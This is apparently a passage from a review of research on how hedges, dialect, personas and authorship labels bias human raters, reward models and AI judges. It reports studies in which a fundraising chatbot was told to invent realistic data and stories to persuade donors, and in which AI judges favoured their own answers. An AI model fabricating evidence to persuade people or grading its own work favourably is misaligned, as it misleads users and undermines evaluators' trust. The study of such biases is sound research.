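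Other participants had an AI that gave five confident wrong answers early on and was reliable afterwards. In the reliable rounds, they made the right choice only 86% of the time. But people whose AI had instead hedged five right answers recovered fully, reaching 98%.

A rater usually gets no such feedback. Blinding also makes it harder to learn from experience, because a rater who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't connect the answer's hedges with that model's record. This drawback is usually small compared with the benefit of hiding a famous name.

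Hedges can sometimes help people answer more accurately even when they are unrelated to whether the AI is right. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people, most of them assisted by a fictional AI search engine, to answer difficult medical questions. The researchers added hedges at random to the AI's right and wrong answers. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people agree with the AI less often and give more correct answers. The gain seemed to come from following fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

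A randomly placed hedge can give readers a reason to check an answer, even though it doesn't show which answers are wrong. The medical answers linked to sources, so people who became doubtful could look further. The puzzle participants had only the AI's message to rely on, which may be why poorly placed hedges didn't help them.

Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had effects that were weaker and not statistically significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" raises doubts about the speaker, while "it's not clear" suggests that the question itself is unsettled. If so, part of the reaction to a hedge is an identity effect, although the experiment doesn't establish that the two wordings have different effects.

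### Whether raters should mark hedges down

How a rater should treat a hedge depends on what the rater is comparing. Suppose two models are asked to name the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila, and only one hedges.

| Hedged answer | Plain answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Luganville | Port Vila | Plain |
| Port Vila | Luganville | Hedged |
| Port Vila | Port Vila | Plain |
| Luganville | Luganville | Hedged |

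A rater who knows the capital can get all four right, but one who doesn't may choose the plain answer every time. If the models hedge mostly when they are wrong, choosing the plain answer works well when the two answers name different cities, because the plain one is usually right. But it fails whenever both are wrong, and training on those comparisons makes the chat model state its mistakes more confidently.

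Penalizing hedges can make sense when a rater has to pick which of two answers is more likely to be correct, but it can still be harmful in training. The reward model needs to learn that hedges are useful on doubtful answers and unhelpful on reliable ones, and it can learn this only if the ratings reflect the difference.

One way to get such ratings is to ask about the hedging itself. In *MetaFaith* (2025), annotators judged which of two versions of an AI assistant expressed its uncertainty more helpfully and reliably, after seeing three answers from each version to the same question. A rater who doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu can still tell that an assistant should have hedged if its three answers name different cities.

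## Experiments that give a chatbot a persona or a dialect

A chatbot can write in its user's dialect, speak with an accent, or play a character with a name and a temperament. Some researchers hope such changes will make people more comfortable with AI and more willing to trust it. Most experiments measure whether people like the chatbot, and very few measure whether its persona or dialect affects how well they spot a wrong answer.

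### Standard English or the user's own variety

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, words and phrases common among LGBTQ+ Americans. Each person watched two short videos psychologists had made to show how much people overlook, then answered questions about small details, such as the color of a woman's watch. An AI agent offered help in standard American English after one video, and a second agent offered help in the person's own variety after the other video.

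Participants saw only the opening of an agent's response, such as "I'd be happy to help" followed by "I would say it's", and never an answer, so they could judge the agents only by how they spoke. For each question, participants chose either to use the AI's response or to work out the answer themselves. The researchers measured reliance as the share of questions on which a person chose the AI.

After each video, participants rated their trust, satisfaction, frustration and social presence (the feeling of being connected to the agent). At the end, they chose which agent they preferred. In the table, a positive d favors the standard English agent, and a negative d favors the agent that used the participant's own variety.

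| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Less frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Social presence | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Preference | 0.44 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Speakers of African American English favored the standard English agent on everything except social presence. Queer slang speakers found the standard agent less frustrating but felt more connected to the agent that used slang, and as a group they did not prefer either agent.

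In both groups, people who were more satisfied with an agent also relied on it more, but the two were only loosely related, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.44. A developer who asks users how satisfied they are therefore learns only a little about how often those users will accept the model's answers.

GPT-4 translated the agents' lines from standard English, and the researchers kept only the lines that at least four of five checkers matched to the intended variety. The checkers did not judge whether a translated line sounded as confident as the original. Since confident wording can affect ratings, a translation that sounded slightly less confident could have lowered reliance even if nobody minded the dialect.

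The figures in the table also leave out about a fifth of participants, who did not think the agent had really used the intended variety. Some may have missed the dialect, and others may have noticed a poor imitation and disliked it, so the effect across all participants could be smaller or larger.

Participants also explained their preferences in writing. One thought the agent's African American English "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another objected to a machine talking this way, particularly if its programmer "isn't Black". A third wrote that the agent seemed not to know "how to speak proper English".

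In Basoah and colleagues' study, comments from this group suggest that people preferred the standard English agent at least as much because it was clear and formal as because the AI used African American English unnaturally or disrespectfully. The paper treats the second reason as the primary one. However, only 3.4% of comments called the dialect agent unnatural and 1.4% called it disrespectful, while 15.6% described the standard agent as easy to understand and 11.6% mentioned its formality. Almost 9% said the dialect resonated with the commenter. People may not put all their reasons into a short comment.

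Queer slang speakers were more enthusiastic, and 32% of their comments expressed positive feelings about the slang. "I enjoy being called diva!" one wrote. Basoah and colleagues suggest the groups differ because people often grow up speaking African American English at home but usually pick up Queer slang later in life.

### A written dialect and a spoken one

If the standard agent's main advantage was that people found it easier to understand, part of the problem may be reading the dialect rather than hearing it. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested African American English in both text and speech. They took 100 conversations in which a chatbot played a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant, and had AI models rewrite the chatbot's turns in light, medium or strong dialect. University students who regularly spoke African American English then rated the conversations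 on five-point scales.

In text, the standard English version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Ratings generally fell as the dialect grew stronger. The strong versions also kept less of the original meaning, so their low scores partly reflect changes in content. But the light and medium versions kept the meaning well and still scored below standard English.

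In speech, an African American voice improved the ratings, which were highest when that voice used standard English wording. With light dialect, the voice still rated higher than the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to use the chatbot, but strong dialect again rated poorly.

One possible explanation is that the models wrote dialect largely by changing the spelling, with the strong versions averaging more than three such changes per turn. People who speak African American English every day may rarely read it respelled, and respelled text can be slow to read and can look like caricature. A voice can convey the same pronunciation without odd spelling. If so, processing fluency (how easily people read the text) explains part of the penalty for written dialect. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by comparing dialect grammar in ordinary spelling with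 the same grammar respelled.

The evidence from speech is thin because only 8 people rated the speech, compared with 12 for the text, and each accent had a single synthetic voice. The African American voice was modeled on a clip from an interview and the standard voice on a clip from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, so listeners may simply have preferred a voice that sounded like conversation.

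### The same dialect from a person and from a machine

People usually pick up a dialect from their family and neighborhood, so it reveals something about their background. Because a chatbot's dialect comes from its training and instructions, a listener may ask why the developer wanted it to talk that way. A sentence that sounds ordinary from a neighbor can sound like an imitation coming from a company's product. The participant who objected to a non-Black programmer was reacting to who made the agent as well as to its words.

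People also expect software to use standard English. One of Basoah's participants wrote that the standard agent sounded "normal and like an actual AI". *DialectLLM* (2026) reports a similar expectation among native speakers of six varieties of English. These speakers compared replies in the kind of dialect a user might write with replies in a toned-down version meant for an AI assistant. They preferred the toned-down version in most pairs, from 53% for Indian English to 99% for Irish English. Some said the stronger dialect was too informal for an assistant, or that its grammar was unsuitable for an AI.

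But some of these reactions have little to do with machines. People who speak nonstandard dialects also face the complaint about "proper English," and sharing a dialect does not remove the prejudice. In the meta-analysis of recruitment studies, raters with a nonstandard accent were no fairer than other raters to applicants with one.

An experiment could separate the two by showing readers the same standard and dialect texts, with half of the readers told that a person wrote them and half told that an AI did. The extra penalty for a machine would be

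(standard − dialect, labeled AI) − (standard − dialect, labeled human).

A positive result would mean that people object more to the dialect when a machine uses it than when a person does, and a result near zero that they react the same way to both. None of these chatbot studies included the human label, so how much of the penalty is specific to machines remains unknown.

The answer affects how far research on human speakers applies to AI. Both kinds of reaction favor standard English here, but they may not always do so. A rater might respect a human speaker's dialect but dislike the same dialect in a chatbot, and no experiment on accents in job interviews could reveal that difference.

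### Eight temperaments for one charity

Personas can also differ in temperament. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Europe chat for three minutes with "Alex", a fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. Alex ran on GPT-4o and had eight versions, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and rational or emotional arguments. Participants then chose how much of an imaginary €10 to donate.

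Participants rated the rational versions 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones, and the pessimistic versions 0.37 points less competent than the optimistic ones. Pessimism also lowered trust by 0.22 points. Authority had no significant effect on perceived competence or trust.

Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions (p = 0.07). People gave slightly more to the pessimistic fundraisers, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), though they trusted them less.

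That is odd, because people who rated Alex as more competent and trustworthy also donated more. Each extra point on the competence rating was associated with €0.92 more in donations, and each extra point on the trust rating with €0.97 more. If those ratings had caused the donations, pessimism should have reduced them by about €0.55 per person. Perhaps generous people also give higher ratings, or perhaps the gloomy stories moved people to give despite their doubts about the speaker. Either way, the persona's effect on ratings did not predict its effect on donations.

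The result for authority is hard to interpret because many people didn't notice whether Alex was authoritative or submissive. In a separate test with 193 people, 89% recognized Alex's attitude and 74% the style of argument, but only 59% recognized the level of authority. Fewer than a quarter of those who met an optimistic, submissive Alex recognized it as submissive. This attempt to create an authoritative manner had little effect, but the experiment doesn't rule out that such a manner could have one.

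The content also changed with the persona. The researchers told the rational versions to use statistics and the emotional ones to tell personal stories. Optimistic versions described successes, while pessimistic ones focused on loss and death. All eight were instructed to make up realistic data or stories. A listener who found the rational Alex more competent may have been responding to its invented evidence, so these differences can't be attributed to identity alone.

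### Voices, names and gender

Researchers can change a synthetic voice without changing the words, which allows a closer equivalent of the matched-guise experiment. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier research of this kind, in which listeners tended to find British-accented agents more credible, and Black voices less competent but friendlier and funnier. These patterns resemble stereotypes about human speakers, though some evidence suggests they weaken when a voice is obviously synthetic.

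In one experiment, 33 teachers worked in groups of three with "Phoenix", an AI teammate with a British, Indian or African American voice. The model and its instructions were the same for all groups. The teachers ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving a shipwreck, drew Phoenix as they imagined it, and rated it.

Ratings of Phoenix's proficiency did not differ significantly between the accents, but the drawings differed. Nine of the ten teachers who heard the British voice drew a machine, while 12 of the 17 who heard the Indian or African American voice drew a person. Another six teachers saw only text because of a technical fault, and five of them drew a machine.

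There were so few teachers that the ratings could easily have missed a real difference. The drawings are suggestive, but a different researcher supervised the sessions for each accent, so the supervisors could have influenced how the groups treated Phoenix. Teachers in the same group also influenced one another's impressions. The conversations were live, so Phoenix did not say the same things to everyone.

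Some listeners may not recognize the identity a voice is supposed to convey. In *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS*, Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic voice from recordings of an African American speaker reading standard English. African American professionals recognized the voice as African American, but a broader sample of Americans did not. That broader sample overwhelmingly identified a white synthetic voice correctly. When the researchers showed them this result, the professionals suggested that other listeners expected a Black speaker to make grammatical mistakes.

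An experiment that gives a chatbot a voice meant to sound African American could find no identity effect simply because the raters missed the cue. The effect could also differ between raters of different backgrounds who have the same attitudes, because some would hear an African American speaker and others would not.

Using only one voice for each type of speaker is a weakness here, as it was in the research on human accents. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026), 388 people rated how extroverted four synthetic voices sounded. They could tell the extroverted female voice from the introverted one, but did not consistently tell the two male voices apart. Because each type had only one voice, this difference may come from the particular recordings rather than from gender. Participants also rated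 the speaker's personality, not the quality of any answer.

The evidence on names and gender is weaker still. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Araujo in which a chatbot with a human name and informal language seemed more human. Araujo changed several features together, so it is unknown how much the name contributed. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of users of a menstrual health chatbot, reports that one woman felt more comfortable once she noticed that the chatbot used feminine grammatical forms for itself in Urdu, although nobody had designed it to seem female. This shows how easily a gender cue can arise, but the evidence that it affected comfort is one person's account.

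None of these experiments compared ratings of identical answers from a chatbot that claimed to be an expert and one that did not. The closest evidence is the research on medical labels, in which participants judged advice more reliable when it was attributed to a physician. But that label also identified the source as human, so the research can't show how a chatbot's ratings change when it introduces itself as a specialist.

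### Liking a chatbot and believing it

A preference for standard English is valid when raters are asked which assistant they would rather use. It becomes a distortion when a developer treats it as evidence that the standard English answers were more accurate. To test whether a persona or dialect causes raters to misjudge accuracy, researchers need answers they know to be right or wrong.

Most of the studies above don't show whether people accepted false statements. Basoah and colleagues withheld the answers, Finch and colleagues asked about qualities such as warmth and trustworthiness, and Genç and colleagues asked for impressions and a donation. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, drew on more than 2,000 conversations and found that a model's warmth predicted both how much people trusted it and how useful they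 found it. A rating of usefulness seems closer to a judgment of quality, but it doesn't show whether anyone accepted a false statement either.

The review of anthropomorphism describes one experiment that did measure perceived accuracy, in which Cohn and colleagues compared a chatbot that called itself "I" with one that called itself "the system". The pronoun had limited effects on how accurate and how risky the information seemed, and the direction of these effects sometimes differed between contexts.

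Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran the clearest test of persona and correctness. Their 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. For example, it might name Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins. The chatbot was neutral for some participants and warm for the rest.

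To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. The rewrites began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask another AI before they answered, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their own attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked every time and others never did. So giving raters a search button would not by itself prevent a friendly tone from influencing their judgments.

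The two chatbots' content matched closely but not perfectly. Participants could ask follow-up questions, and the live replies may have differed in more than tone. The neutral chatbot also seemed fairly warm, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 5.7 for the warm one, so a chatbot that sounded cold might have produced a larger difference.

Yazan and colleagues also cite research by Takayanagi and others in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. Both results suggest that a pleasant persona can hide poor answers. The more pressing question about African American English is whether the dialect can make good answers look wrong, which neither result settles. Basoah and colleagues propose showing participants actual answers of varying accuracy, which would help to answer that question.

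A chatbot's friendly manner can sometimes help people do better at a task. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people use a chatbot to find an embassy on a map. Of those who used a friendly version, 76% chose the right building, compared with 62% of those who used a blunt one. Users of the friendly version were also more satisfied with the conversation (d = 0.36).

The friendly chatbot also repeated directions when people seemed confused and added remarks about landmarks, either of which could have helped them find the building. A third group, who followed plain written directions with no chatbot, did best.

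Participants also rated how effectively the chatbot had helped them with the task. These ratings did not differ significantly between the friendly and blunt versions, despite the 14-point gap in success. Nobody had told the participants whether they had found the embassy, so they judged the help without knowing if it had worked.

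## What reward models and AI judges show about the same biases

A reward model can score thousands of answers, far more than a human rater can, so researchers can give it the same answers in several tones or dialects and compare the scores. They can do the same with an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. Both learned from human writing and human choices, so their scores may partly reflect how people respond to a speaker's identity. It is hard to tell which people's responses they reflect, because the raters are only some of the people the models learned from.

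### What a reward model can reveal about its raters

Developers usually build a reward model by pretraining a language model to predict text from a huge collection of writing, then adjusting it to fit raters' choices. A bias in its scores could come from those choices, from the pretraining text, or from an input unlike anything in its training data, which makes its scores unreliable. Better instructions for raters would correct only a bias that came from the raters.

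In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on different base models, Llama and Gemma, while controlling the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still favored different values, which the researchers traced to the probabilities the base models had assigned to words before reward training. Two developers could therefore use the same ratings and end up with reward models that have different biases.

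So a bias in one reward model is weak evidence that its raters share it. The evidence is stronger if the same bias appears in the choices the model learned from.

### Hedges and confidence scores

Researchers have checked both for bias in how they rate hedging. Zhou and colleagues took a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project and gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an answer.

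| Opening | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "The answer is" | 4.03 |
| Emphatic, such as "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 |

The order matches the choices in the model's training data, where plain texts did slightly better than emphatic ones and hedged texts did worst, but the model's gap is much larger. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 5.89 means that the plain opening would win 99.7% of comparisons, while people only slightly preferred unhedged text. One likely reason is that the openings contained no answer, so the reward model could score only their tone, while people had compared whole texts that differed in many other ways. The scores are therefore better evidence of the direction of the raters' bias than of its strength.

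In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a stated confidence score to complete answers without changing their wording. They chose the score at random, from 7 to 10 for the high version and from 0 to 3 for the low one. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher confidence score. When the researchers put low confidence on the better of two answers and high confidence on the worse one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

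The reward models favored high confidence even in poor answers, which shows a bias. Rewarding confidence is reasonable when the answer is good.

This bias is hard to trace to raters. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for confidence scores nor answers that state them, so raters had little chance to reward high numbers. Perhaps the models generalized from raters' reactions to confident wording, or learned from ordinary text that high scores go with good things.

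The researchers then retrained a reward model on four copies of each pair, with high and low confidence attached to both the answer that had won the original comparison (chosen) and the one that had lost (rejected). They minimized

−log P(chosen, high beats chosen, low) − log P(rejected, low beats rejected, high).

The new reward model scored rejected answers higher when they stated low confidence, and it chose between answers with no confidence score about as well as before. On school mathematics problems, a small Llama model trained with it had a typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy that was 6.44 percentage points smaller than with standard training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

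The method uses raters' original choices to determine which answers deserve confidence. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded sure, retraining would make the reward model favor high confidence on that answer.

### Dialect in the answer and in the question

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Software converted the prompts and answers into African American English using grammar and spelling rules. A reward model counted as accurate when it gave the better answer the higher score.

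All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text. The drop averaged about 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. With the standard prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN. It reversed that ranking when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Both answers in each pair were in African American English, so an equal penalty for the dialect would cancel out, and this drop doesn't show that the models penalize it. Unfamiliarity with the dialect is a more natural explanation, and Mire and colleagues found that preference datasets contain little of it. Conversion errors may also have blurred the difference between some answers.

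The researchers tested for a penalty against African American English by comparing scores for the same text in that variety and in standard English. They used the converted answers and a second set of 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets in African American English with a standard English translation. A positive d means the standard English versions scored higher on average.

| Text | Average d | Range across models | Standard English scored higher | African American English scored higher | No significant difference |
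|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated answers | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 models | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs | −0.07 | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 models | 9 models | 2 models |

The reward models showed a strong and universal preference for standard English when the other version was machine-translated, but the results were mixed when people had written both versions. Speakers of African American English rated social media posts altered by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The reward models may have given the machine-translated text lower scores because it was awkward, and readers may have done the same with respelled chatbot replies.

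The direction of translation also differed, from Standard English in the first collection and from African American English in most of the second. If reward models favor whichever version reads more naturally, that would explain both results. But the human-written texts had no prompt and did not resemble a chatbot's answers, which could also have weakened a real preference. Nobody has yet tested natural African American English in the format that reward models normally score.

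Mire and colleagues also found that the reward models scored standard English replies higher even when the user's message was in African American English. This test also used machine-translated text, so it may overstate the models' preference. A chat model trained on those scores would learn not to answer in the user's dialect. That may suit many users, since speakers of African American English in the chatbot experiments often preferred the standard version.

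In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) varied the dialect of the question rather than the answer. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem, with the problem written in either standard or African American English, so any difference in scores came from the user's dialect.

| Topic | Reward with standard English minus reward with African American English |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
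| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Eight of the ten models showed a significant overall difference, but the effects were small (d of 0.25 or less), and their direction depended on the topic and the underlying language model. A steady dislike of African American English among raters would not produce this pattern. Among reward models from the research institute Ai2, one built on a base Llama model favored standard English by 0.41, while one built on a version trained to follow instructions favored African American English by 0.19.

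Yang also scored single words and word fragments as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The two sets differ in meaning, so this comparison is weaker evidence about dialect than the matched problems are.

### Tracing the dialect bias to its source

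One way to rule out raters as the source of a bias is to test models that never received human feedback. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked language models which adjectives suited the speaker of a text, without mentioning race. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated African American English with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three models were trained without human feedback, so the prejudice must have come from the text they learned from.

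Training on human feedback did not remove this bias against the dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had received such training, produced positive adjectives when the researchers named African Americans as a group but negative ones when they gave only text in the dialect. The training seems to have improved how the models respond to the group's name without changing how they respond to its dialect.

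Unfamiliarity with the dialect also plays a part. Yang found that nine base models were worse at predicting text in African American English. On average, they gave the actual next piece of text only about 57% as much probability as they did in standard English. Yang also compared how different texts would change a model during training. The dialect and standard versions of the same problem pushed the model in less similar directions (0.35, where 1 is identical) than two unrelated standard English texts did (0.57). Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a standard text had almost the same effect as switching to the dialect (0.36).

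So the dialect partly resembles damaged text to a base model, but that can't fully explain the results. Dialect reduced the accuracy of models' answers by 3.09 percentage points, while random damage or translation into another language reduced it by at most 1.23. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects or nonstandard spelling could explain the negative adjectives, and concluded that it couldn't.

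These results show that a dialect bias can arise without raters, but raters may still add to it. Measuring their contribution would take a training experiment that none of these studies ran. Researchers could collect one set of choices from people who read answers in both varieties and another from people who read the same answers in standard English only. They could then pair each set of choices with the same texts and train two reward models from the same base model. Only the raters' reaction to the dialect would differ systematically between the two sets, so a penalty that appeared only in the first reward model would have come from the raters.

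### Two dialects side by side

Human feedback usually comes from comparisons, which remove differences in how harshly people rate but also put two speakers' identities side by side. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, studied the effect of this using 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in African American English.

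Three language models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and articulation. When given one tweet at a time, they generally gave the standard version higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones, though the differences were mostly small to moderate. The differences were larger when the prompt included both versions. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52%. Naming the two dialects in the prompt increased the differences further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

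Additional versions of Llama showed bias in the same direction, but side-by-side presentation without dialect names did not consistently increase it.

Most of the human-written pairs in Mire's experiment came from the same collection of tweets, and the reward models had no consistent preference on those pairs. The results may differ because a reward model gives one overall score, whereas Kondapally and colleagues asked about traits chosen for their role in racial stereotypes. Asking how "articulate" a tweet is invites a judgment about the person who wrote it. Asking raters about clarity or professionalism could do the same, though asking whether a calculation is correct should do so less.

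No one has tested whether human raters react to pairs this way. If they do, the comparisons that developers use to cancel out differences in rater severity would also strengthen identity effects.

### Human and AI labels

A label in the prompt can affect an AI judge more than it affects a person. Haverals and Martin gave people and 13 language models the same comparison of stories by Queneau and GPT-4. The AI judges chose GPT-4's text 49.4% of the time with no labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The difference between true and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points for the AI judges and 13.7 for people.

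Calculated the same way as for the human readers, the label effect for AI judges is 0.72. An AI judge choosing between two equally good texts would pick the one labeled as human about 67% of the time, compared with 57% for a person. All 13 models had a larger effect than the human average. The bias persisted when the AI label read "written by an award-winning AI", so it doesn't depend on Queneau's prestige. It also appeared when 14 models judged stories written by all 14, with a shift of 25.8 points.

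People and AI judges responded differently to the lipogram, the story that was supposed to avoid the letter "e". Few people chose GPT-4's faulty version, even when it was labeled as Queneau's. The AI judges chose it in 11 of 38 runs with true labels and 23 of 36 with swapped labels, and one praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Language models are often poor at tasks involving individual letters, so the judges may have been unable to check the rule. If so, the result fits the pattern among people, whose ratings also seem to depend more on identity when they can't verify an answer.

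Haverals and Martin also collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model explained its choice between the same two texts, once with true labels and once with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in about a third of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the texts followed the rules of the style, the argument favored a different text after the swap 30% of the time. Arguments about clarity did so only 9% of the time. A sensible explanation about the text is therefore no evidence that an AI judge ignored the label.

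Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed human bias against machine creativity from their training, including from human preferences. The experiment can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of the rest of the training. It also can't show that 34 points is a more accurate measure of the human bias, because people can overlook a label, while an AI judge may give more weight to whatever is in its prompt.

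### Model names

AI judges also respond to the names of particular models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote one blog post on each of ten topics, then judged all 30 posts without names, with the true names, and with two arrangements of false names.

Posts generally did better under the name "Claude" and worse under "Gemini". Gemini chose its own post as the best 45.3% of the time without names, but 11.3% of the time with true names. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under their true name, but only 18.5% of the time when they were labeled "Gemini". False names moved the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of qualities such as coherence moved by no more than 12. When judges vote for the best post, a slight difference in ratings can completely reverse the result.

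The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten topics. The researchers also changed all three names at once, so a post that lost votes under the name "Gemini" was competing with another post that had gained the name "Claude". The result shows that names matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of each name.

A famous name also combines two influences, the model's reputation and the judge's recognition of itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of reputation by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". To remove the influence of writing style as well, they had each of ten models pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and the models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7.

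Without labels, several models gave their own selections higher scores. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that separated the quality of each model's selections from the severity of each judge, much like the sum of quality, identity effect and severity used earlier for human ratings. They left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion falling on two adjacent scores. Among the remaining judges, the average preference for a model's own work was 0.003 points, or practically zero.

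Self-preference returned when the selections were labeled. Among selections of similar quality, those labeled "your own" scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges favored work labeled as their own. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, most raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

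The effect was smaller, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, when the same models rated research proposals. The "your own" label raised ratings of novelty and excitement but slightly lowered ratings of feasibility.

### Self-preference without names

If labels caused all self-preference, hiding them would solve the problem. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that it hardly helps when the judges read full answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The researchers calculated

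self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the judges ranked the same answers, differences in answer quality don't explain this self-preference. Removing the list of scoring criteria did not reduce the effect.

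For 200 of the questions, the models also ranked the answers with the names visible. Self-preference averaged 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible, so hiding the names did not reduce it.

This result and the large name effects in the blog experiment can both be true because the two studies measured different things. If the name "Claude" makes every judge rank an answer two places higher, the formula subtracts that shared change and the self-preference score stays the same. Names could therefore have changed the medical rankings considerably without changing the score. The finding gives reason to doubt that blinding removes self-preference, but it doesn't justify showing judges the names.

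The text itself must account for most of the effect. Chae and colleagues' result also suggests this, since blind self-preference disappeared when there was no prose to judge, although choosing story ingredients differs from medicine in other ways too. A model might recognize its own style. It might also apply the same standard when writing and grading answers, which would produce self-preference without any belief about the author and so would not be an identity effect.

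Ansari and colleagues' formula can't distinguish these explanations or show which judges were right. Their physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so when a model disagreed with the other seven about its own answer, it may sometimes have been the better judge.

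## Human-graded tests of what models can do

People usually judge how capable an AI model is by its test scores. On some tests, a computer decides whether each answer is right. On others, a person judges the answer, so their beliefs about who wrote it can change the score.

### Which results depend on judgment

A computer can grade a model's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing the final number with the correct one, and it can grade a program by running it on prepared inputs. A confident tone or a famous name doesn't affect either check. Essays, legal memos, advice and conversations have no answer key, so a person has to judge them.

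How a test is graded matters more than its subject. On an exact-match test, a wrong sum scores zero however well the model explains it. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor who asks the same question votes for the answer they prefer, which may be wrong.

Using only computer-checked tests would avoid the problem but leave out much of the work people want to know about. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give the reliance on easily graded tasks as one reason that benchmark scores are weak evidence of how models would do in real jobs. They gave models regular tasks from their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards they expect of human staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models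 met the employee standard, although two of them lead Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Much of this shortfall probably comes from the tasks themselves, which require models to gather context and use several tools. But graders may also judge work more strictly when they know an AI did it, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each factor contributes.

### Votes without names

Arena hides model names until after the vote, so labels have little chance to affect its rankings. Visitors can also compare named models, but those votes don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some visitors try to get around the blinding by asking a model its name. An AI classifier flags those conversations for removal, and they make up less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

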